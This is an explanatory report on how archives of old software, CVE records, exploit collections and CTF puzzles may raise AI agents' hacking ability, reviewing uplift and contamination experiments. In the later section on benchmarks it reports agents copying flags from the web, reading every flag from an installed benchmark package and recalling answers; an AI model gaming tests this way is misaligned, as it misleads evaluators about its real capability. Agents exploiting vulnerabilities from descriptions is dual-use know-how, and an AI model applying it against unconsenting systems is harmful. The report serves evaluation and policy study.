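# Archives of old software, exploits and web pages as a source of hacking ability in AI agents

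## What the archives hold and how an AI agent could draw on them

Public archives keep old programs, source code, manuals and web pages, along with records of security flaws and worked examples of how to exploit them. People built these collections for historians, students, programmers and security staff, but AI agents can now read them too. An AI agent is a language model that works in steps towards a goal, using tools such as a command line or web search. Whether archives have a reason to limit access depends on how much they add to an agent's ability to break into computers, which is an open question.

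A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a program or procedure that uses one. A known vulnerability is one that somebody has already published, often with a fix. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the people who maintain the software. Some owners never install published fixes, and legacy systems (old software or hardware still in use) often get no security updates. An old record of a vulnerability or exploit can therefore stay useful to an attacker for as long as somebody runs the old program.

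### The kinds of archive

The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, has one of the largest public collections of old software. In 2013 it began offering programs through emulators, which imitate old machines inside a web browser and let visitors start a decades-old program with one click. By 2023 the collection had more than 250,000 items, including Apple II disks that a software historian copied in full from the original floppies, and emulated pocket calculators with their manuals. The collection's purpose is historical, and many visitors come to play games. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps another large archive, the National Software Reference Library, which holds programs in their many versions. It supports digital forensics, the examination of computers for evidence.

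Those collections mostly hold finished programs, which are machine instructions that people find hard to read. Source code is the text that programmers write. Software Heritage (2026), a project with roots in the French research institute Inria, holds 28 billion files of it. Its activity report for 2025 (Software Heritage, 2026) traced the 27 billion files it then held to 421 million projects. In IP Paris' interview *When the code changes* (2025), co-founder Stefano Zacchiroli described how his team takes outside information about a vulnerability and its fix and follows both through the linked histories of all the archived code. This lets the team list the copies that contain the flaw and lack the fix, and warn the people who use them. Defenders can also use the archive to detect tampering. If two captures of the same project differ in their earlier history, and not just in their latest additions,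 somebody has rewritten that history, perhaps to hide malicious code. Zacchiroli's group keeps independent copies of the archive in several European countries in case a government or a company cuts off the original.

Web archives are even larger. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which has run since 1996, passed one trillion saved pages in October 2025, according to the organization's *One Trillion Web Pages Archived* (2025). Journalists use it to recover deleted statements, and Wikipedia's editors rely on it to keep citations working. The Internet Archive cites a 2024 Pew Research Center finding that 38% of web pages from a decade earlier were no longer accessible. Old security advisories, hobbyist forums and manufacturers' support pages disappear too, and some survive only as archived copies.

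Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007, gives away its captures of web pages in bulk, whereas the Wayback Machine serves people who look up one page at a time. beSpacific's *Common Crawl*, a short notice on a research blog, puts the archive at more than 300 billion pages, and Common Crawl added 2.2 billion in its November 2026 crawl. Its users include researchers in many fields and developers of language models.

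Vulnerability records form a separate, more specialised kind of archive. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE, is a public list that gives each published flaw a number beginning with a year. Before it existed, the same flaw could circulate under a dozen names (Rijo, *CVE*, 2026). A record describes the flaw, lists the affected products and versions, and links to advisories. An attacker who reads it still has to find or write an exploit. The list opened with 321 records in 1999 and had passed 240,000 by October 2024, according to *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity* (2024) by MITRE, the non-profit that runs the list. Monthly counts in *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, add up to about 48,000 new records in 2025 and 109,000 in 2026 up to 5 December. That brings the total to roughly 400,000, with more than a quarter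 of the records less than a year old.

The list is intended mainly for defenders, whose scanning tools match the software on a network against it. NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds severity scores and standard product names, which help security staff decide what to fix first. NIST processed nearly 42,000 records this way in 2025, more than in any earlier year, but still could not keep up. Since April 2026 it has put the most critical records first and left the rest without a schedule (NIST, 2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA publishes a much shorter list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, which had 1,754 entries in October 2026 by Rijo's count.

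Exploit collections hold the attack code that CVE records leave out. The best known is the Exploit Database, a free public service run by the security training company OffSec. It gathers exploits from direct submissions, mailing lists and other public sources, along with the vulnerable software they work against. OffSec's *About The Exploit Database* lists its intended users as vulnerability researchers and penetration testers, whom organisations pay to attack their own systems. In *A Follow-up to the Exploit-DB and 0day.today Comparison*, apparently from 2023, Baines counted about 45,000 exploits covering nearly 25,000 CVE numbers. His employer, VulnCheck, had evidence of real attacks on only about 500 of those vulnerabilities. That figure is a minimum, since many attacks leave no public trace, but it suggests that criminals have made little use of most of the collection.

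The dispute over whether such a collection does more good than harm is older than language models. According to the Exploit Database's history, a hacker known as str0ke started a public exploit archive, milw0rm, in 2004 because another source had gone private and begun to charge. He announced in July 2009 that he would close it, but demand from users was so strong that he changed his mind the next day and kept it running until he could find a successor. Dark Reading's *Hacking And Exploit Site Milw0rm Closes Its Doors* acknowledged that security professionals had used the site for good and others for harm. A popular toolkit for penetration testers included a copy of the archive.

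Old manuals attract the least attention. Bitsavers, which the Computer History Museum lists as a software history resource, offers scanned documentation for old machines, along with some of their software. If a system's maker has gone out of business, a scan may be the only surviving account of how the system works. Engineers need that scan to keep the system running, and an intruder might need it too.

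### CTF Archive at Arizona State University

Security training material can disappear too. In a capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, each puzzle is a small program, encrypted message or website with a deliberate weakness, and solving it reveals a secret string, the flag, which earns points. Organisers can spend months on the puzzles, but the contest runs for 24 to 48 hours and the servers usually shut down when it ends.

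*CTF Archive* (Gupta, Gabani and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at Arizona State University to keep old capture-the-flag puzzles playable. Other collections already stored the files, but the files alone are often not enough to run a puzzle. It may need a particular kernel or version of a system library, and the setup instructions may be missing or wrong. Students who want to learn about encryption can then end up spending their time repairing an installation instead.

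For each puzzle, the team first collects the contest's name and year, the puzzle's category and the points it was worth. It then rebuilds the original environment inside a container, an isolated space that holds the exact files a program expects. The team reuses the original set-up if it survives and otherwise works out the missing parts, sometimes using write-ups, which are players' published accounts of how they solved a puzzle. Each puzzle has a document explaining how to host it again. Students work in a browser with an editor and a command line already set up. For some puzzles, only the finished program survives, with the flag inside it. In these cases, the platform stores a mathematical fingerprint of the flag so that it can check a student's answer without revealing the flag.

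Gupta and colleagues report more than 650 puzzles from over a decade of contests, and their breakdown by category adds up to 700. It includes 261 puzzles in cryptography, 168 in attacks on compiled programs and 125 in reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Users had solved puzzles 7,395 times, and about 70% of those solutions were in cryptography, largely because students saw those puzzles first on the page. About a thousand students in a required security course could use the archive for extra credit in autumn 2024.

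NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US government, soon adopted the collection as a benchmark for their hacking ability. Gupta and colleagues also suggest using it to train models that look for vulnerabilities. These two uses conflict, because if the puzzles or their solutions are in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model's score on them no longer shows how well it can solve puzzles it has never seen.

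### Three routes from archive to agent

Archived material can reach an agent through training, through retrieval, or through study of a preserved program.

Before an agent starts any task, developers train its model by adjusting the parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts a very large body of text well. That text usually includes bulk web captures, and Common Crawl itself describes its data as the crawl that trains AI systems. Whatever the model retains from an exploit or a manual is available in every later task without access to the archive, even if the archive has since withdrawn the document. The training data includes nothing published after a cutoff date, and the model recalls a page that exists in one copy far less reliably than a text repeated across hundreds of sites. Developers can also train a finished model further on a narrow collection,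 as researchers have done with solved CTF puzzles. Outsiders can do the same with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain.

Retrieval means looking up documents while working. An agent that encounters an unfamiliar program can search for its manual or CVE records, much as a human tester would. It can find documents newer than its training data, and obscure ones that the model never learned. The agent must be able to access the archive at that moment, which gives the archive's staff some control. The Internet Archive already blocks some high-volume automated traffic, though it does so to keep the service running.

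An agent can read a preserved program's source code or run the software to look for flaws that nobody has recorded. A flaw in a thirty-year-old program matters in practice only if the same code is still in use outside the archive. That may often be the case, because programmers copy old code into new products. According to Zacchiroli, 99% of digital products reuse open-source code.

AI agents can now find many flaws by examining code directly. In Epoch AI's data, new CVE records rose from 4,275 in January 2026 to 17,223 in November. A large jump coincided with the April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find vulnerabilities on its own. By late May, Anthropic had counted more than ten thousand serious bugs found with it. Epoch AI cautions that reporting habits also affect the CVE totals, so AI may not account for the whole rise. Anthropic's partners used the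 model to harden their own software, not to search an archive. These figures don't show how much the model relied on the old exploits and advisories in its training data.

### Uplift

Uplift is how much better an attacker or an agent does with some material than without it, all else equal. For a set of tasks, let p₁ be the share that an agent completes with the material and p₀ the share that the same agent completes without it, given the same tools, time and budget. Then

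uplift = p₁ − p₀.

In an invented example, an agent solves 55 of 100 puzzles when it can consult old write-ups and 40 when it cannot. The uplift is 15 percentage points, which excludes the 40 puzzles it solves anyway. Researchers can compare time or cost in the same way, which matters when an agent would eventually succeed without the material but succeeds sooner with it.

A success count alone gives only p₁. The 7,395 solutions at CTF Archive are proof that people used it, but measuring how much it taught them would require a comparison with similar students who lacked it. Likewise, when an agent breaks into a test system and its log contains an old exploit, the agent used the exploit but might have succeeded without it.

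Uplift depends as much on the agent as on the material. A write-up that greatly helps a moderately capable agent can give almost no uplift to a weak agent, which may be unable to follow it, or to a very strong one, which may not need it. Results from one generation of models therefore apply poorly to the next.

p₀ is harder to measure for some routes than for others. For retrieval, the experimenter switches off the search tool and runs the agent again. For training, the experimenter needs a second model that never saw the material but is otherwise like the first, which is expensive for a large model. For a preserved program, removing the program also removes the task, so the useful question is whether the agent could have got a copy elsewhere.

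Copies make it harder to judge how much any one archive adds to an agent's hacking ability. The Exploit Database collects much of its content from other public sources, so closing it would leave many of the originals in place. Exploits as a class could give agents a large uplift even if any one collection of them adds little. Archive operators who are considering restrictions need to know the uplift from their own collection, but no known study measures how much a whole archive helps an agent.

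### Recall, transfer and independent skill

Suppose an agent solves a puzzle from a 2019 contest. It may have used recall, reproducing the answer from a write-up it saw in training. It may have used transfer, which means applying a learned pattern to a new case. For example, it may have learned from many older puzzles that a certain mistake in an encryption scheme gives away the key, then spotted that mistake in a puzzle it hadn't seen before. Or it may have used independent skill, working out the answer from the puzzle itself with a general command of mathematics and programming, as it would have done even if it had never read about an attack. One solution can involve all three at different steps.

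The role of the archives depends on which explanation is right. An agent that can only recall is dangerous mainly to systems with known, unfixed vulnerabilities. If an agent can transfer what it learned, old material can also help it attack software that no archive describes. If its ability comes mostly from independent skill, withholding the archives would change little.

Dates are the simplest way to detect recall. An agent without web search cannot be remembering the answer to a puzzle that first appeared after its model's training data ends. A sharp fall in success between older and newer puzzles suggests contamination, although the newer puzzles may simply be harder. CTF puzzles suit this test because each belongs to a contest with a known date. CVE numbers are less suitable because, as Rijo explains, the year in the number marks when somebody reserved the number or made the flaw public,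 and the flaw itself may be far older. Experimenters can also alter an old puzzle so that the published answer fails but the method still works, then check whether the agent submits the published answer.

Neither test separates transfer from independent skill, because an agent can apply a learned pattern to a new or altered puzzle. To separate them, researchers have to compare a model trained on the hacking material with one trained without it, using cases new to both. The second model will still have learned to program from other people's text, so its skill is independent only of the material the researchers removed.

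A report that an agent found a zero-day does not establish how the agent found it. The agent is unlikely to have simply recalled the flaw, since no CVE record of it existed. Recall is still possible, because a programmer may have described the bug on a forum years earlier without realizing it was a security problem. Without a second agent trained on different material for comparison, readers also cannot tell whether the agent relied on patterns from old exploits or on a close reading of the code.

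## Experiments that give agents old solutions and records

Several research teams have compared agents with and without archived material. Most were trying to build better hacking agents, and none set out to measure the effect of an archive. They tested CTF write-ups, stored exploits and vulnerability records, but not old manuals or a whole archive.

### Write-ups as hints

The comparison closest to a measure of uplift comes from *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, at Monash University and Amazon, built the CTF-Dojo training environment from Arizona State University's CTF Archive. They searched 8,361 public write-ups for explanations of 658 of the archive's puzzles and found 252, which covered 150 puzzles. They deleted the flags from these write-ups, and two of the researchers checked that none remained.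 Six models then attempted the puzzles both with the original description alone and with a matching write-up added if there was one.

On average, the models solved 168 of the 658 puzzles without write-ups and 217 with them, a gain of 49 puzzles, or 7.4 percentage points. But only 150 of the puzzles had write-ups. If results on the other 508 stayed the same, the write-ups raised the solve rate on those 150 by 49/150, or about 33 percentage points. This estimate varies widely between models.

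| Model | Solved without write-ups | Solved with write-ups | Gain over all 658 puzzles | Implied gain over the 150 with a write-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 46.4% | 10.2 points | 45 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.0% | 39.7% | 6.7 points | 29 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 30.4% | 33.9% | 3.5 points | 15 points |
| Qwen3-Coder | 23.9% | 32.5% | 8.6 points | 38 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.2% | 24.3% | 7.1 points | 31 points |
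| Qwen3-14B | 12.9% | 21.1% | 8.2 points | 36 points |

The last column is only an estimate, because results on the unmatched puzzles will have varied a little by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved the most puzzles without help, also gained the most from write-ups. At least in this group, the stronger models still benefited from them.

An agent given a write-up still has to carry out the solution. If the models' success rate without hints on the 150 puzzles matched their overall rate of about 26%, a 33-point gain would raise it to just under 60%. They would still fail about four in ten puzzles despite having a published solution. Their actual rate without hints on these puzzles may differ, since players may prefer to write up certain kinds of puzzle.

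The gains also varied by category. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 47% to 69% on miscellaneous puzzles, but only from 15% to 21% on attacks on compiled programs. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that write-ups help most in categories where the same methods recur. The pattern could also arise if some categories had more matching write-ups.

The write-up in this experiment described the same puzzle the agent faced. The nearest real-world equivalent is an attacker who has a published exploit for the exact program that a victim has failed to update. The result is weak evidence of how much an agent gains from solutions to other puzzles. The 33-point gain may also understate how much write-ups help overall, because the models had probably read many of them in training. If so, the agents had some help from write-ups even in the condition without hints, and the 33 points measure only the extra benefit of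 having the text at hand.

Varying the settings between attempts also raised the scores. With four attempts at each puzzle, DeepSeek V3 solved 156 puzzles at least once when the set-up stayed the same and 217 when the researchers varied it. Some of those 61 extra solves probably came from getting past faulty set-ups, but the gain was larger than the 23 or so puzzles that the same model gained from write-ups.

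### Training on old solutions

Agents can also learn from write-ups of puzzles they will never face. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 6,188 write-ups from 543 contests held between 2017 and 2025, used other language models to turn them into simulated practice sessions, and trained open-weight models on those sessions.

The models were tested on 323 puzzles from three benchmarks, set at high-school, university and professional level. A Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters solved 71 of them (22.0%) before the extra training and 108 (33.4%) after it. Its score rose from 65.9% to 82.4% on the school puzzles, from 4.7% to 13.5% on the university ones and from 5.0% to 17.5% on the professional ones, though the last gain is only five puzzles out of 40.

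The team left out every write-up from the contests that supplied the test puzzles, so the extra training is unlikely to have taught the model the answers. The improvement therefore suggests that old solutions can help against targets they do not describe, which makes it matter more for the policy question than the CTF-Dojo hints.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from hacking knowledge. The researchers compared the trained model with one that had received no extra training. A stricter comparison would give the second model the same amount of command-line practice on tasks unrelated to hacking. Another model in the study, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in software engineering, solved none of the school or university puzzles before training and 46% of the school puzzles afterwards. Its score of zero on easy puzzles suggests that it could not work in the test's format,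 and practice on other subjects might have fixed part of that. The simulated sessions also came from DeepSeek V3, a much larger model, so the smaller models were learning its working habits as well as the content of the write-ups.

A training experiment in CTF-Dojo supports this doubt. Zhuo and colleagues trained the same Qwen3 models on 486 records of successful attempts at the archived puzzles, after removing the text of any write-up used as a hint. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 31.9%, close to the 33.4% it reached with Cyber-Zero's 9,464 practice sessions, so about a twentieth of the material produced most of the gain. A modest number of good worked examples may be enough. If so, limiting bulk access to write-ups would do little to stop this kind of training.

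This second experiment also comes closer than the other studies to testing a complete archive, since the team started with almost all of the puzzles in CTF Archive. But the 486 records covered only the 274 puzzles that two stronger models had solved. Both the puzzles and those models contributed to the gain, and the experiment provides no way to separate their contributions.

Developers want more material of this kind. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers and named the scarcity of good training data as one of the field's three main open problems. One system it covers, Cipher, learned from just 300 write-ups of exercises on the practice site HackTheBox, and its 7-billion-parameter model matched one ten times larger.

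He and colleagues also describe a move towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on puzzles and receives a reward when it succeeds. This method requires puzzles that still run and a way to check the flag, but no human solution. If the trend continues, developers will value collections of playable puzzles more and write-ups less.

All of these experiments give write-ups to models already trained on a large part of the web. They therefore measure the effect of additional hacking material, which may be much smaller than the effect of having any at all.

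### Looking things up during the task

In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval from CTF write-ups, but first measured how much of the write-ups' content language models already knew. They condensed more than a thousand write-ups into 1,996 pieces of technical knowledge and wrote two questions about each. Five models did well when the right technique was listed among several choices, with accuracy above 70% even in a relatively weak category. The models did poorly when they had to work out which technique suited a given situation.

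The models had evidently learned most of the techniques in training but had trouble matching them to the right puzzles. Ji and colleagues therefore built CTFAgent, an agent that looks up relevant knowledge after reading a puzzle's code and again after proposing an attack. Running on GPT-4 Turbo, it solved 73 of 100 school-level puzzles with retrieval and 59 without it. On a harder set of 200 university-level puzzles, it solved 18 with retrieval and 13 without it.

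The agent also had better tools than earlier systems. When the researchers removed those instead, its scores dropped to 61 on the easier set and 8 on the harder one, so tools mattered more than retrieval on the harder puzzles. A better model also helped. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 11 of the 27 easier puzzles that the full agent had failed. Each agent had one run per puzzle, so the five-puzzle difference on the harder set could easily be chance, though the 14-puzzle difference on the easier set is less likely to be.

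*CRAKEN* (Shao, Xi and colleagues, 2025) found a much weaker effect on the same harder set. The study let an existing agent retrieve from 1,298 write-ups, which excluded any from the contest that supplied the test puzzles so that the agent could not look up the answers. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent solved 19% of the puzzles without retrieval and 21% with it. A version that also mapped the links between concepts reached 22%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o each gained one percentage point, while GPT-4.1 lost two and DeepSeek V3 lost one.

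These differences are too small to show much. One percentage point is two of the 200 puzzles, and a success rate near 20% has a standard error of almost three points. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, retrieval also raised the average cost per solved puzzle from $0.52 to $0.68.

The researchers then changed what the collection contained. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 16% of the puzzles with 135 exploit scripts in place of the write-ups, 17.5% with 4,656 samples of ordinary code, and 15.5% with all three kinds of material together. All three scores are below the 19% it reached without retrieval. Explanations of how somebody solved a problem seem to have been more useful than exploit scripts alone, though the experiment used only 135 scripts and the Exploit Database holds about 45,000.

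Finding the right document was a large part of the difficulty. The system rated only 44% of the documents it retrieved as relevant, and it rejected 73% of the hints it drafted because the documents did not support them. A bigger collection can make this worse by adding more documents that seem relevant but aren't.

### Removing the knowledge bases of six systems

In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open-source systems for automated penetration testing. Each system ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and attempted 22 website-hacking tasks twice. A success earned two, three or five points depending on difficulty, for a maximum of 130. Six systems had knowledge bases, mostly collections of attack examples and techniques, and the researchers ran these six again with the knowledge bases removed.

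| System | Score with knowledge base | Score without it | Change after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | 88 | 84 | −4 |
| LuaN1ao | 83 | 90 | +7 |
| XBow-Competition | 77 | 71 | −6 |
| CyberStrikeAI | 55 | 61 | +6 |
| H-Pentest | 48 | 49 | +1 |
| Cruiser | 42 | 57 | +15 |

Four systems scored higher without their knowledge bases and two scored lower. Most of the changes amount to no more than one or two successes, so they may be chance. Cruiser's change was larger, and the researchers found a cause in its logs. Its knowledge base contained sample passwords, and the agent relied on them so heavily that it failed to get past simple login pages. Without the samples, it found the right credentials through its own testing.

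The agents also made little use of the collection. LuaN1ao's agent completed a lookup in 22 of 44 runs, and Cruiser's in only 9. When agents did search, they often found notes about a weakness the target did not have and spent time trying to exploit it. The experiment therefore tests these particular ways of connecting an agent to a collection. An agent that searched more often and judged the results better might have gained something from the same material.

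Stored exploits clearly helped on one task, which involved a known vulnerability with a CVE number. CTFSOLVER runs its stored exploits against each page it finds, without the model having to call them. It succeeded in both attempts at this task with the knowledge base and in neither without it. XBow-Competition also failed the task once its knowledge base was removed, but CyberStrikeAI solved it only after its own was removed. A tested exploit supplies a step at which agents often failed. According to Peng and colleagues, in about 57% of the attempts on known vulnerabilities, the agent linked the target to the right CVE number but could not produce a working exploit.

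As in the CTF-Dojo result, the old material helped when it matched the target exactly. A general collection of attack knowledge did not reliably help.

The study also tested two general-purpose coding agents with a command line and short instructions. They scored 72 and 69, and each beat nine of the 13 specialised systems. Changing the underlying model often affected scores more than the knowledge base did. With Claude Opus 4.6, CTFSOLVER rose from 88 to 106 and XBow-Competition from 77 to 99. The newer GPT-5.2 lowered both scores, partly because it tended to stop early.

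### Vulnerability records

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the description in a CVE record helps an agent. An agent running on GPT-4 had five tries at each of 15 known vulnerabilities in open-source software, 14 from CVE records and one from an academic paper. It exploited 13 of them (87%) with the description and one (7%) without it.

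Recall does not explain this result, because the agent exploited nine of the eleven vulnerabilities that became public after GPT-4's training data ended. The other nine models in the study, including GPT-3.5, were too weak to benefit from the description and exploited nothing even with it.

The 80 points combine two kinds of help. The agent only had to exploit a flaw when it had the description, but otherwise it first had to find the flaw the researchers intended. GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases without the description, but exploited only one of them. The study shows a large effect in 2024, but it had too few vulnerabilities (15) and capable models (one) to give a precise figure.

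Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, made a much larger comparison. Their benchmark contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. The agent has to produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program and leaves the fixed version running. This proves that the flaw exists, but a working attack usually requires more. The researchers defined four levels of information, each of which includes everything in the one before:

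- Level 0 provides the vulnerable source code.
- Level 1 adds a short description of the flaw, with a median length of 24 words.
- Level 2 adds a crash report that shows where the program fails.
- Level 3 adds the fix and the corrected source code.

Level 1 resembles a CVE record for open-source software. Level 3 resembles a source code archive that preserves a project's full history, including its fixes. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks (2026)* treats level 1 as the most realistic of the four, because levels 2 and 3 give away parts of the solution. That objection makes sense for a test of skill, but attackers can often read a published fix. Wang and colleagues note that attackers routinely study fixes to work out how to attack systems that have not installed them.

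An agent running on GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the vulnerabilities at level 0 and 9.4% (141 of 1,507) at level 1. Success rates rose further at levels 2 and 3. The description more than doubled the success rate but added only about six percentage points, compared with 80 in Fang and colleagues' study. The tasks were harder because a typical project had almost 390,000 lines of code and many flaws needed a long, precisely built input. Level 0 has the same weakness as the earlier comparison, since the agent may look for any flaw but gets credit only for the intended one.

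### Results with newer models

Agents have improved so much since then that the original CyberGym task leaves little room to measure uplift. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) analyses one complete run in which the agent's final inputs crashed the vulnerable version in 1,435 tasks, about 95% of the total. Extra information could raise that crash rate by only a few percentage points. The true success rate is lower, because some of the crashes came from a flaw other than the intended one.

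*CyberBinGym* (2026) tests agents on a harder version of the problem, in which they have the compiled program but not its source code. Written descriptions no longer reliably helped. With them, an agent running on the Kimi model reproduced 70% of the vulnerabilities, up from 64%. OpenAI's Codex reproduced 86%, down from 90%, and turned 20% into working exploits, down from 24%. In one case, the description led Codex straight to the faulty part of the program, which it found without the description only after exploring unrelated parts.

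Access to the fixed program made a much larger difference. When agents had both the vulnerable and the fixed version, the reproduction rate rose from 55% to 90% and the exploit rate from 10% to 25%, while the average cost fell from $36.59 to $31.42. In 17 of the 26 successful runs reviewed, the agent directly used differences between the two versions. The samples are small, with 20 to 40 tasks at each level of program size, but a 35-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

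This result concerns preserved programs more directly than any of the write-up experiments, but it does not show that attackers need an archive to get them. Vendors have to publish the fixed version for users to install, so an archive could matter only for the old version, and only if no other copy is easy to find.

Newer agents can also succeed without using the flaw they are told about. *ExploitGym* (2026) gives agents a vulnerability and tests whether they can turn it into a working attack and capture a flag. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 120, while several other models managed 15 or fewer. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 36 flags, 21 of them without using the intended vulnerability.

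No study found so far repeats the write-up experiments with models as strong as Mythos Preview or its successors, and the older results do not show whether such models would gain more or less from this help than weaker ones. In CTF-Dojo, the model that solved the most puzzles without help gained the most from write-ups, but in *CyberBinGym* the stronger of the two agents gained nothing from descriptions.

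## Tests of whether agents solve puzzles or remember the answers

Researchers often measure an agent's hacking ability with a benchmark of old capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles. The scoring program checks whether the flag, a string of characters, is right, but not how the agent got it. Archived puzzles usually keep their original flags, and many write-ups include them. An agent can therefore score by copying or recalling the flag without solving the puzzle.

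The methods in write-ups can carry over to puzzles from other contests, as the Cyber-Zero experiment suggested, but a copied flag is useless against any other target. Scores on archived puzzles are therefore most misleading when used to predict how an agent would do against a target with no published solution.

### Looking up the answer during a test

An agent with web access can find an answer that its model never saw in training, even if the puzzle appeared after the model's release. NIST calls this solution contamination, to distinguish it from contamination of the training data. NIST searched the records of its own tests on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from past contests. It found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a puzzle with a flag or walkthrough from the web, and one in which the older o3 did. It found none for the other models, which included Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's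 R1. Many agents also tried to guess flags from words in the puzzle descriptions, but none succeeded. NIST suggests that benchmark developers share solutions only on request, to keep them away from agents and out of training data.

In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), of the South Korean university KAIST, found that agents looked up answers much more when web search was part of their routine. They took D-CIPHER, an existing agent that divides the work between a planner and an executor, and built a second version that could search the web. They ran both versions on GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 180 puzzles from the NYU CTF Bench, a collection from contests held between 2017 and 2023. Each model had up to three attempts at a puzzle, with a spending limit of about $3 per attempt.

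Running three models on 180 puzzles gives 540 results. The agent solved 68 of these (12.59%) without search and 130 (24.07%) with search, so search almost doubled the score.

The logs of the search version contained 71 cases of lookup. In 63 of them the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it used a public write-up to solve the puzzle. In one case the agent installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained every flag, and read the answer there.

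The 71 lookups and the 62 extra solves measure different things, although the numbers are close. Lee and colleagues counted lookups across all the logs, which cover up to three attempts per puzzle. They counted a puzzle as solved if a model got it right at least once, and the 62 is the difference between the totals with and without search. A lookup adds nothing to that difference if the version without search also solved the puzzle. The agent can also gain an extra solve without looking up the puzzle, by reading about a general technique and applying it.

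Search could also be harmless and unnecessary. On one 2023 puzzle, the agent with search read general tutorials about attacks on compiled programs before it found the weakness. The version without search solved the same puzzle by examining the program.

If each of the 63 copied flags produced a separate solve, the search version had 67 other solves, one fewer than the version without search. Copying could therefore account for the whole gain, though the agent might have solved some of the puzzles whose flags it copied even if it had not found them.

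Shao and colleagues' retrieval experiment on the same benchmark also suggests that most of the gain from web search came from exact answers. Without access to those answers, their agent gained at most three percentage points from retrieval, whereas open web search added more than 11 in CTFusion. The comparison is rough because the models and set-ups differed.

Lee and colleagues instructed the search version to begin every plan with a web search, reasoning that human players do the same. Their result therefore shows how often an agent finds answers when told to search the web, which is a poor guide to how often agents search for answers by choice.

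### Recall without a search tool

Recall is harder to detect than lookup because it leaves no web request in the log. The training data for all three models ran past 2023, so it may well have included solutions to the archived puzzles. Lee and colleagues looked for signs of recall in two ways.

The first test added an instruction telling the agent to ignore anything it already knew about the puzzle and rely on its own reasoning. The original Claude model was no longer available, so this test covered only GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Together the two models solved 49 of 360 (13.6%) without the instruction and 35 (9.7%) with it. GPT-4.1 fell from 26 solves to 17 and Gemini from 23 to 18.

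Lee and colleagues attribute much of this drop to contamination. But an instruction cannot erase a model's memory, and a model may be unable to distinguish a remembered solution from its own reasoning, so recall could account for more than the 14 lost solves. It could also account for fewer, because the instruction not to use "any pre-trained knowledge" may have discouraged the agent from applying ordinary security knowledge too. A difference of 14 in 360 is also small enough to be partly or wholly due to chance.

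CTFusion tested agents in five live contests in July and August 2025, after the models' training data ended. No write-ups existed yet, so the agents could not recall or look up solutions. CTFusion passes all the agents' answers through a relay that counts as one team in the contest, to avoid filling the scoreboard with machine teams. The relay forwards only the first correct flag for each puzzle. It also keeps a separate record for each agent, so that one agent's success does not close the puzzle to the others.

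On average, the agents solved 14.4% of the archived puzzles and 6.3% of the live ones. These averages cover the three models on both D-CIPHER and another agent, EnIGMA. All six combinations did better on the archived puzzles. The live percentages are consistent with a total of 176 puzzles, of which each combination solved only nine to 17.

The live puzzles may simply have been harder. CTFtime, a website that tracks contests, gives each one a weight based on participation, results and community votes. The live contests had an average weight of 39.6, compared with 31.6 for the archived ones. But two of the five live contests raised that average, and the other three had weights of about 24.5, below the archived average. The weights are also coarse, since they describe whole contests rather than individual puzzles. Lee and colleagues conclude that they cannot separate the effect of difficulty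 from that of contamination.

With GPT-4.1 and Gemini, D-CIPHER solved about 5.4% of the live puzzles. The instruction lowered its archived score from 13.6% to 9.7%, which roughly halves the gap with its live score. Harder live puzzles could explain the rest, and so could remembered answers that the agent used despite the instruction.

These models are also far weaker than those of late 2026. A stronger model may remember more solutions, but it may also solve more puzzles without them, so the twofold gap between archived and live scores may not hold for current agents.

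### Asking for the flag without the program

Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, tested recall more directly and with newer models. They used 88 reverse-engineering puzzles, of which 27 came from picoCTF, a contest for high-school students, and 61 from the NYU benchmark. They ran nine Claude and GPT-5 models on D-CIPHER, the agent Lee and colleagues used.

To test recall, the researchers gave each model a puzzle's description, without tools or access to the program, and asked for the flag. Claude Opus 4.7 produced two of the 27 picoCTF flags exactly (7.4%). Some models also produced partial matches, which shared at least four consecutive characters with the real flag. The partial-match rate was 25.9% for both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, and 18.5% for Codex, a GPT-5 model specialised in programming. On the NYU puzzles, no model produced an exact flag or exceeded 3.3% for partial matches.

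The exact matches are strong evidence of recall, because a long flag is very hard to guess. Partial matches are weaker, since flags often contain words connected with the puzzle. The test can also miss other kinds of memory. A model that cannot reproduce the flag may still recall the encryption method a program used, or may recognise a solution only after seeing the code.

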